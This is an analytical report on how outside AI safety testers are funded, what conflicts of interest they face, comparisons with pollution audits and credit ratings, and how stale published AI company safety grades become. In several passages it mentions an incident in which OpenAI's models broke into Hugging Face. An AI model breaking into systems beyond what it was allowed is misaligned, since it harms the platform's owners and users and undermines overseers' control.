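OpenAI gives free model credits to any tester that needs them. It does not regard the credits as a financial incentive, because testers use them mainly for the evaluations. METR is less sure, because it also uses free tokens from developers for its research and engineering, which saves it money that it might otherwise have to raise. NPR quotes a METR disclosure that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Even a developer that has never paid METR could withdraw either one after a harsh report.

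Google DeepMind said that it pays testers fairly for their time, checks their governance and commercial ties beforehand, and has measures to ensure that payment never depends on their conclusions. The company did not describe these measures or say how much of any tester's income it provides, so outsiders cannot tell how well the measures work. Anthropic and Meta left the question about independence blank, and Z.ai had no testers to describe.

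These answers also show how loosely developers use the word "independent". The institute first asked whether each company had commissioned testers with no financial or governance ties to it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta all answered yes. But Google DeepMind pays its testers, OpenAI listed only three of its testers as free of financial ties, and Meta named Scale AI, in which it had bought a 49% stake in 2025, as one of its testers. A yes therefore shows only that a developer used outside organizations.

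### How the testers are funded

| Tester | Money from developers | Other funding | On OpenAI's list of testers without financial ties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No payment for assessments, but free access and tokens | Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for market-rate fees | Not established; also offers a monitoring product | No |
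| Irregular | Probably fees from OpenAI | Not established | No |
| SecureBio | Probably fees from OpenAI | Not established | No |
| Gray Swan | Not established | Not established | No |
| UK AISI | No financial ties, according to OpenAI | UK government | Yes |
| US CAISI | No financial ties, according to OpenAI | US government | Yes |

METR has by far the best-documented finances in this group. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to CNBC, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Commitments differ from contributions because donors may pay them over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors that October, more than the year's total contributions, and most of that money probably arrived later. Still, METR has enough support to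 keep turning down fees, and it took no payment from OpenAI when it investigated how the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR has more money than before, but it still employs fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands. So it cannot examine every important model in depth, whatever terms developers offer.

UK AISI is among METR's donors, so two of the three testers on OpenAI's list are not entirely separate from each other, though this funding does not tie METR to a developer. Government money can also bring pressure, since a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country might not welcome a very harsh report. Nothing in the survey suggests that this has happened.

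The most useful missing figure for commercial testers is the share of their income that comes from each developer. A firm with three equally large clients gets a third of its fees from each, well above the 10% or 15% benchmark used in other professions. Apollo Research worked for three developers in the survey, but it may have other clients and other income. Its monitoring product could make it less dependent on testing fees, but if the same developers bought the product, they would have a second way to reward or punish the firm.

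### Ties that do not appear on an invoice

METR cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies or donations made at their direction. This is stricter than a ban on company money alone, but it does not cover everyone with a stake in a developer. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn. Eric Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn is also a director of the Future of Life Institute, which links him to two of the best-known assessors.

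A donor who still held shares in Anthropic would gain if the company did well, and so might prefer a mild report. But people who fund research on AI's dangers could equally want a severe one. There is no sign that either man has tried to influence METR's conclusions. The tie is still worth disclosing, because shares in a company like Anthropic can be worth far more than any testing fee.

Testers and developers are also linked through staff. METR has employees who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Testers who used to work for a developer may give former colleagues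 the benefit of the doubt, but they also know where the developer is likely to cut corners, and few people without such experience could do the work.

It matters more whether former employees keep shares in the companies they assess. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from work on that developer, which protects its findings better than disclosure would. METR tries to reduce conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any that remain in its reports.

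Developers could also support a tester through a joint research fund or a company foundation. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out grants and investments from any organization that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. OpenAI's answers do not show whether Irregular, SecureBio or Gray Swan receives such support.

### The case for paying testers

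According to the Frontier Model Forum, rigorous testing needs people who understand both AI and a specialty such as biology or computer security, and repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of staff time and computing power. The Forum also wants assessors to judge independently. Someone has to pay for this work, and donors may not be willing to do so for every release.

OpenAI argues that outside testing needs stable funding. It offers all its testers compensation, though some decline it. The compensation can be direct payment, free use of its models or both, and OpenAI says the amount never depends on the results. Google DeepMind argues that compensating testers is fair, since they spend working time on a product that will earn the developer money.

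Payment may also make outside testing more dependable. METR, a charity, chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. Developers cannot plan releases around testing that a charity may decline to do. Fees let a testing firm hire staff in advance and take on less interesting jobs. They could also attract testers with no links to the donors who fund much of AI safety research.

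Apollo Research, an outside tester, defends charging developers fees. It wants AI evaluation to develop like larger, established industries in which clients pay for assessments. It refuses work if the fee depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. However, these rules don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one developer.

Such rules do not stop testers from wanting to be hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavorable report may wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

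Even some of those who pay or accept fees see them as temporary. Apollo Research asks for market rates only until better mechanisms are available. Anthropic, which is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, said in its announcement that pooled or government sources should eventually fund this work. For now, developers that want more testing than donors will fund have to pay for it themselves.

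## Does being paid by the rated company change the verdict?

Published surveys, contracts and test reports from AI developers and their testers show who pays for an assessment, but not whether payment changes the result. Measuring that would require comparing paid and unpaid assessors of the same model, or following one assessor through a change in its funding. Researchers have made such comparisons in other industries. The strongest is a field experiment on pollution audits in India. Credit ratings have a longer record, but nobody has run an experiment on them.

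### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the scheme, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

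Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They put a random half of all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

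Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect it. For soot and dust in chimney gases, the auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading in that range shows compliance without looking implausibly low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

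Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings, which came from a few very dirty factories, are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

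Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases when a factory was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in over 70% when it was above ten times the limit. More honest audits changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The researchers also doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. Factories could have kept looking for lenient auditors if they had still chosen them, even with a pool paying the fees. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could have taken the money and kept inventing figures.

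When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules but not at the others. The bonus may explain the rise, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else could have contributed. They also found tentative signs that audit firms reported more accurately at factories under the old rules after a recent repeat check. Those factories still paid their auditors, so repeat checks may help even when the factory pays.

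### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s the main agencies began charging the borrowers, known as issuers. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the suggestion that cheap photocopying led to this change, because investors could share ratings without paying for them. An AI assessor that publishes its reports has the same difficulty charging readers.

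Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. During the four years between, the two agencies often rated the same bond, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this period to test the effect of payment. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain this, since it would also have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

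S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer was likely to pay a large fee or had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better rating. In a summary of their study of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. The rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

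This distortion is much milder than the one in Gujarat, where auditors made up readings. One likely reason is that investors could compare a bond rating with the company's accounts and would eventually see whether the company defaulted, while hardly anyone repeated the auditors' measurements. The harm from a conflict of interest seems to depend on how easily others can check the work.

The study also doesn't show whether S&P's ratings were more accurate before or after the change. S&P may have been too harsh when investors were its customers. Investors also have a stake in the ratings, since those who already hold a bond don't want it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings lean toward the paying client's position, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors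 who examine the ratings closely. Charging the readers of a rating instead of the rated company may therefore replace one bias with another.

Ownership can have a similar effect to fees. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. A ban on fees from those companies would not have removed this tie.

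### More raters and more choice

Regulators have often hoped that competition would make credit ratings more accurate. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, they could see what happened to ratings from Moody's and S&P where the new competition was strongest.

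The two older agencies became more generous. When Fitch's share in an industry was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A-. Comparing each firm only with itself over time lowers the estimate to one in nine, with weaker statistical support. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

They also became worse at predicting defaults. One of several analyses compared firms that S&P rated as speculative with those it rated as safer, "investment grade" borrowers. The speculative firms were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

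Fitch did not enter industries at random, so some other difference between industries could explain part of the result. Becker and Milbourn checked several such differences and found that Fitch had not grown faster where borrowing was booming. Companies' accounts also predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so Fitch had not simply entered industries that were harder to rate. Their preferred explanation is that an agency protects its reputation to earn future profits, so if competition reduces those profits, the agency has less to lose by pleasing a client today.

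Competition does not always lower quality. Becker and Milbourn cite research on insurance companies, whose ratings became more informative after S&P entered a market with only one established rater, and evidence that competition has good effects among stock analysts. But investors who use stock analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and analysts make short-term predictions, so their mistakes show quickly, whereas a bond may not mature until 10 or 20 years after its first rating. If AI developers could choose among more testing firms, they might get more tests done, but the reports would not necessarily be stricter.

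Letting issuers choose their agency also allows rating shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and publishes only the best one. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this mathematically. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rating agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The agency shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

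An agency in this model will inflate a rating if it gains more from the fee than it expects to lose in reputation. Inflation is more likely in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors trust ratings. It is also more likely for large or repeat clients.

Shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency has a 20% chance of mistakenly approving a bad product, independently of the others. A company with a bad product then has a 36% chance of getting at least one approval if it consults two agencies, and a 49% chance if it consults three. Someone who sees only the approval cannot tell how many agencies rejected the product. Bolton and colleagues conclude that, under a broad range of conditions, investors and issuers as a whole do worse with two competing agencies than with one.

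In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay before they knew the rating. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, such a rule removes the incentive to inflate a rating, but the issuer can still hide one it dislikes. Bolton and colleagues therefore want agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer requests. They also want someone to oversee the agencies' methods, because an agency that gets its fee regardless may do less careful work.

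Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds have little opportunity to shop for a better rating, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of these bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Issuers of complex mortgage products could block an unwanted rating by withholding the information needed to produce it. Both situations occur in AI assessments. The AI Safety Index grades companies without their consent, so they cannot shop for a better grade there, but a developer that wants a test before a release can choose a tester whose methods suit it better.

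### How far reputation protects accuracy

Rating agencies have long replied that their business depends on trust, and executives at Moody's have said that reputation matters more than revenue. Covitz and Harrison found support for this view in a 2003 study of ratings by Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, concluding that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. Becker and Milbourn describe that evidence as strong, though their own results are more troubling.

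The two findings are compatible. Fitch was only beginning to win business in many industries during the years Covitz and Harrison studied, so Moody's and S&P still had large future profits to protect. Covitz and Harrison's conclusion also doesn't rule out a small bias like the one Jiang and colleagues found at S&P in the 1970s. An agency may resist pressure in most cases but give in when a fee is unusually large.

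Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge some clients more. But false reporting was still widespread, and the researchers argue from recent American history that relying on reputation has limits, even in markets with only a few firms.

A comparison of two teams at one credit rating agency found that the team that monitored complex debt products after their release judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. Both worked under the same name, so the firm's reputation evidently did not affect them equally. Similarly, a testing firm's leaders may want accurate reports while the staff who deal with a client every week find it hard to deliver bad news.

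### A worked example

The effect of these incentives is easier to see with numbers. The figures here are invented. A testing firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and can expect to keep the contract. It now finds a serious problem. If it reports the problem plainly, the chance that the developer renews falls by half in each of the next three years. The firm would lose $1 million a year on average, or $3 million in total. (This assumes that the firm cannot save on staff or find other work.)

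If the firm writes a soft report instead, there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the omission. Exposure would cost the firm $20 million in lost business, so the expected loss is $2 million. A firm that cared only about money would choose the soft report, because it is $1 million cheaper on average.

Repeat checks that double the chance of exposure from 10% to 20% would raise the expected cost of a soft report to $4 million, more than the $3 million penalty for an honest one. The two cost the same at a 15% chance of exposure. A central pool that paid the firm and also decided where it worked next would remove the penalty for honesty. The table also includes two arrangements that seem to solve the problem but don't.

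| Arrangement | Expected loss from an honest report | Expected loss from a soft report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays the firm | $3 million | $2 million | Soft report |
| Same, with repeat checks | $3 million | $4 million | Honest report |
| Pool pays the firm and assigns its work | None | $2 million | Honest report |
| Pool pays, but the developer still chooses the firm | $3 million | $2 million | Soft report |
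| Repeat checks, but the developer also buys $2 million a year of other services on the same terms | $6 million | $4 million | Soft report |

A pool that lets developers choose their testers fails because a lenient firm still gets more work. Payment in advance would not help much either, because it protects only the fee for the current report, and the firm in this example is worried about losing the next three contracts.

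Repeat checks may have less influence on a small testing firm than on a large auditor with a valuable name, because the small firm has less to lose. A firm worth $8 million cannot lose $20 million, so a 20% chance of exposure costs it at most $1.6 million on average. It would still gain from a soft report unless the chance of exposure reached 37.5%.

Many testers would report the problem whatever the consequences for themselves. Others might soften a report without weighing their own interests. Some psychologists argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, they may honestly believe that a problem is minor, and the threat of exposure does little to deter them because they don't think they are hiding anything. A repeat check could still help, because it brings in a second person with no stake in the client.

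### Does the comparison hold for AI?

An AI testing firm such as Apollo Research has few developers to work for, so losing one client could hurt it more than losing one of its many bond issuers would hurt Moody's. But developers would struggle to replace some testers. Few organizations can do SecureBio's work on biological risks, and a firm with few rivals can deliver bad news with less risk of losing the client. The results for Fitch suggest that this advantage could shrink as more testing firms enter the market.

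Bias is harder to prove in AI testing because there is no settled standard. In Gujarat the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the colleges measured it at the same place with the same methods. Two teams testing an AI model may use different prompts, tools and amounts of computing power, so they may disagree even if both are competent. A tester that wanted to please a developer could choose an easier test, stop early or describe a worrying result as inconclusive without inventing data. Any bias is therefore probably more in what AI testers examine and how they word their conclusions than in the numbers they report.

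Later events also test AI safety ratings less well than credit ratings. Researchers can compare thousands of bond ratings with whether the bonds defaulted. If an AI model causes no disaster, its safeguards may have worked, or perhaps nobody seriously tried to misuse it. Incidents can expose a mistake, but when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, that could discredit an earlier assessment only if the assessor had vouched for the safeguards that failed. Long periods without visible failures resemble the booms in the model by Bolton and colleagues, when inflating ratings poses little risk to a rating agency's reputation.

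Outsiders can repeat some AI tests more easily than a pollution reading, because they can send the same prompts to the public version of a model. But to repeat tests on a helpful-only model that the developer keeps private, they would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

The comparison is weakest for nonprofit assessors. Moody's and the auditors in Gujarat sold their services for profit, while METR relies mainly on donors. METR would earn no fee for a lenient report, and if one were discovered, it could lose the trust its donations depend on. Donors' preferences could still influence its reports, much as investors' preferences can influence the credit ratings they pay for.

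If a tester depends on early access to models, as METR does, reporting honestly would mainly put that access at risk rather than its income, and a funding pool would not remove that risk.

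## How often are company ratings revised, and how old is their evidence?

Company ratings come out about twice a year at most, while developers release new models every few months and sometimes rewrite their safety policies between editions.

### Revision histories

| Rating | Edition | Published | Evidence cut-off | Time since previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | First | Late 2024 | Not established | – |
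| | Summer 2025 | July 2025 | Not established | About 8 months |
| | Winter 2025 | December 2, 2025 | Not established | About 5 months |
| | Summer 2026 | July 7, 2026 | June 3, 2026 | 7 months |
| SaferAI's ratings | First | October 2024 | Not established | – |
| | Second | July 17, 2025 | Not established | 9 months |
| | Research paper | December 2025 | Before February 2026 | 5 months |
| | Update | July 2026 | Not established | 7 months |
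| AI Lab Watch | New scorecard | May 26, 2025 | Not established | – |
| | Last update | September 15, 2025 | September 2025 at the latest | 4 months |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | First | October 18, 2023 | Not established | – |
| | Second | May 2024 | Not established | 7 months |
| | Third | December 9, 2025 | October 2025 at the latest | 19 months |

The Future of Life Institute calls its index biannual and has roughly kept to that schedule. In early December 2026, the institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition, and no winter edition had appeared. This did not yet indicate a delay, because an interval as long as the last one would end in February 2027.

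SaferAI has revised its ratings at a similar pace, but its first ratings are hard to compare with the later ones. Stelling and colleagues explain that in 2024 SaferAI looked at everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers, whereas it now reads only safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, but some of that drop may come from the narrower evidence rather than weaker commitments.

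By early December 2026, AI Lab Watch's last update was more than 14 months old. Zach Stein-Perlman ran the project alone and described it as unfunded in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. He built a new scorecard in May 2025, but four months later he announced on the site that he was no longer maintaining it. He gave no reason and left open whether he would return or hand it to someone else. Because the project had no income, nobody could put commercial pressure on it, but there was also no one to continue it when he stopped.

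The Foundation Model Transparency Index is now updated less often. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still describes it as annual, although that edition came out 19 months after the previous one. The reason is unclear, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers had revised the indicators and added four companies, which may account for some of the gap.

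Even people who follow these ratings closely can miss an edition. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed the 2023 and 2024 editions of the transparency index as related work but left out the third edition, which had been public for seven months.

Such detailed ratings take a lot of work to revise. SaferAI's researchers read over 100 pages of safety frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores. The Future of Life Institute had to cover 37 indicators for each of nine companies before its reviewers could start grading. Revising the ratings more often would require more staff or fewer indicators.

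### How old the evidence is

If the publication lag is *L* days and the next edition appears *T* days after publication, a rating's evidence is *L* days old when published and *L* + *T* days old just before it is replaced. If readers arrive evenly throughout that interval, the evidence is *L* + *T*/2 days old on average when they read it.

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index came out on July 7, 34 days after its evidence cutoff of June 3. The previous edition came out 217 days earlier, on December 2, 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). If the next interval is equally long, the Summer 2026 evidence will be about 142 days old on average during that interval and 251 days old at the end. The table shows how much two possible improvements would help.

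| Arrangement | Average age | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|
| Current lag and interval | 142 days | 251 days |
| Publication on the day of the cut-off | 108 days | 217 days |
| Current lag, but twice as many editions | 88 days | 142 days |

Doubling the number of editions would help more than removing the lag, but it would also cost far more.

These averages assume that readers arrive evenly over time, which is unlikely. Many people learn of the grades from news stories on the day they come out, when the evidence is only 34 days old. The assumption is more realistic for investors or officials who look up a grade because a decision is due, which could happen at any time. Uneven intervals raise the average a little, because more readers arrive during the long ones. The term *T*/2 then becomes the mean of *T*² divided by twice the mean of *T*, which adds only three or four days for the index's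 intervals of about eight, five and seven months.

A more serious problem is that much of the evidence is older than the cut-off. The institute chose the nine companies using a capability leaderboard from April 11, almost three months before publication and before DeepSeek released its V4 model. It sent out its survey on April 20. Google DeepMind and Z.ai reused their previous year's answers on whistleblowing, so part of their July 2026 grades depends on statements from 2025.

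The other ratings reveal less about their lags. The transparency index's researchers finalized their scores before one of them, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the results on December 9, so the scores were at least 39 days old by then. (A colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions, a sensible precaution since Google is one of the rated companies.)

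A publication date can also make scores look newer than they are. Stelling and colleagues mention a safety framework that Anthropic released in February 2026, but the score of 34% is for the May 2025 version. They say this in a footnote, so someone who reads only the score table would not know that Anthropic has since replaced the document.

### The pace of new models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of ability into a single capabilities index. It found in 2026 that the lead on this index had changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead changes about three times by the time the evidence behind the AI Safety Index reaches its average age, and about five times by the time it reaches its greatest age.

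The comparison measures what models can do rather than how companies behave, so it makes the index look more outdated than it is. A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, and two developers can swap ranks without changing their safety practices. But each major release brings new tests, a new system card and often new safeguards. In the Summer 2026 survey, OpenAI's answers about outside testing concerned GPT-5.5. By early September, OpenAI had introduced two more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which those answers did not cover.

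### What the July 2026 grades left out

| Date in 2026 | Days after cut-off | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 3 | 0 | The institute stops collecting evidence and sends it to the reviewers |
| Early June | Under 10 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| June 12 | 9 | The US government restricts Anthropic's most capable models |
| June 26 | 23 | METR publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| June 30 | 27 | The US government lifts the restriction |
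| July 7 | 34 | The institute publishes the grades |
| July 11–13 | 38–40 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| July 24 | 51 | Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 appear |
| September 3 | 92 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |

The restriction concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a suspension of Fable 5 on national security grounds, while *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP carried by NDTV, describes a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners. Reviewers might have marked Anthropic down for releasing a model that alarmed the government, or decided that the restriction showed little about Anthropic's own precautions.

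The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 report discusses Fable 5 and Sol, but neither model counted toward the grades because the reviewers had received their evidence on June 3. The institute states the cut-off on its website, but anyone who reads the introduction and then the scorecard could easily assume that the grades cover everything the introduction describes.

A faster grading process could have covered the events of June. The break-in at Hugging Face happened after publication, so only a new edition or an interim update could cover it. The break-in is directly relevant to two of the institute's indicators: how a company responds to major safety incidents and how well it monitors and controls its models internally.

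Even a serious incident may have little or no effect on a company's overall grade. If every reviewer had lowered OpenAI's grade for current harms by a full letter because of the break-in, its overall score across six domains would have fallen by a sixth of a point, from 2.28 to 2.11, which is still a C. If they had also lowered its grade for risk assessment by a full letter, perhaps after learning that SecureBio had only four days to test Astra, the overall score would have been 1.95, a C-.

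The Winter 2025 edition, which remained the latest until July 7, 2026, does not cover events of similar importance. In the meantime, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and gave selected organizations access to Mythos, which the institute later described as having an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. The institute called the first half of 2026 a turning point in AI capabilities, but the grades available during those months predated it. Mistral had no grade until July.

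### The case for slow revision

As Brundage and colleagues point out, governance changes slowly, so grading it infrequently may be enough. Infrequent revision also makes it easier to keep the method consistent. The Future of Life Institute kept all 35 of its Winter 2025 indicators and added two, on major safety incidents and military use, so most of a company's grade comes from the same questions in both editions.

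Stanford's researchers made several indicators in the 2025 transparency index stricter to make sure that companies disclosed useful information, which made its scores less comparable with earlier ones. Stanford HAI reported that transparency was declining, but lower scores may partly reflect the stricter test. Never updating the indicators also causes problems, because companies can learn to satisfy questions that no longer matter.

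If company practices change slowly, a grade should still be roughly right when the next edition replaces it. One way to check this is to compare the 2026 grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Eight companies appear in both editions, which gives 48 pairs of domain grades. In the table, a step is a move from one grade to the next, such as from C to C+ or from F to D-.

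| Domain | Unchanged grades, out of 8 | Grades that moved two or more steps | Average move in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 0 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Governance | 1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Current harms | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Safety frameworks | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Existential safety | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |

Only 13 of the 48 grades stayed the same, and 17 moved by two steps or more. The overall scores of the top three companies hardly changed. Anthropic's went from 2.67 to 2.66, even though its grade changed in every domain, because the increases and decreases nearly canceled out. Lower-ranked xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point and dropped from a D to an F.

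The grades for individual domains do not fit the idea that governance is stable, because governance grades changed more than grades for current harms, which depend partly on how the newest models perform in safety tests. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each fell two steps in governance, but it seems unlikely that all four became so much worse run in seven months.

A change in the reviewers or their judgment more plausibly explains at least part of the drop. Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance at Oxford, joined the panel for the 2026 edition, and the reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies that disclose almost nothing about whistleblowing. With so few reviewers, one opinion can change a company's grade. If two reviewers give a company a D and a new third reviewer gives it an F, the average falls to 0.67, which is an F if the institute rounds down, as it appears to. Because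 individual grades are confidential, nobody outside the institute can tell whether this happened.

Missing information may explain other changes. xAI's grade for information sharing, which depends partly on answering the survey, fell three steps when the company stopped replying. The two new indicators could also have changed some grades for current harms, even at companies that did nothing differently.

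More frequent editions would not solve this problem. If reviewers' judgments vary this much, monthly grades would change even if the companies did nothing differently, and readers might think the companies had changed. Detailed criteria can produce steadier results. SaferAI used 65 criteria in both its July 2025 ratings and its December paper. Between the two, Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21% and xAI from 18% to 16%, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed at 33% and 20%. For these companies, the July scores were still within two points of the December ones.

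### When a stable score hides a change

Scores this steady can conceal an important change, so they are weaker support for slow revision than they seem. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking. xAI dropped the thresholds from its final framework, published in August, yet its score in December was only two points lower than in July.

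Similarly, after Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, readers had to rely on the old framework's C+ for more than four months before the new one received a B-. The old grade was close enough for readers who only wanted a rough idea of the framework's quality.

But someone checking whether Anthropic still promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous would have been misled, because Anthropic had weakened that promise. The institute now recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. It says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios led its story about the Summer 2026 edition with the retreat from safety commitments.

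The grades for safety frameworks barely reflect this retreat. Between the two editions, Anthropic's and Meta's grades each rose by one step, OpenAI's did not change and Google DeepMind's fell by one step. Small changes in these grades are therefore poor evidence that nothing important happened between editions.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. They point out that without a log of changes, outsiders struggle to tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat. A rater could compare each new version of a framework with the last and report any changes within days, without regrading the whole company.

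### Which indicators age fastest

A single grade for a company combines evidence that becomes outdated at very different speeds. The table sorts the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators by how long a finding is likely to stay useful. The sorting is approximate, and a few indicators could go in another row.

| Useful for | Number of indicators | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 10 | Tests of dangerous capabilities and how hard testers tried to bring them out, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, outside testing and review, four safety benchmarks, major incidents |
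| Months | 19 | Safety frameworks, preparation for extreme risks, protection of safeguards and privacy, watermarks, bug bounties, military use, published instructions for models, incident reporting, public statements, policy positions, answers to the survey |
| Years | 8 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and culture, voluntary commitments |

The ten fastest-aging indicators mostly concern a particular model. A developer may test one model thoroughly and rush the next, so a new model can make the old results obsolete even if the developer's testing policy stays the same. Five of the six risk assessment indicators are among these ten, so that domain's grades are the most likely to be out of date a few months after publication.

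Indicators in the middle group can stay accurate for a year and then become outdated in a day, when a company publishes a new policy or signs a military contract. A fixed schedule suits them badly because monthly checks would usually find nothing new, while checks every seven months could leave a grade based on an outdated policy for half a year. A rater could instead watch for announcements and revise only the affected indicators.

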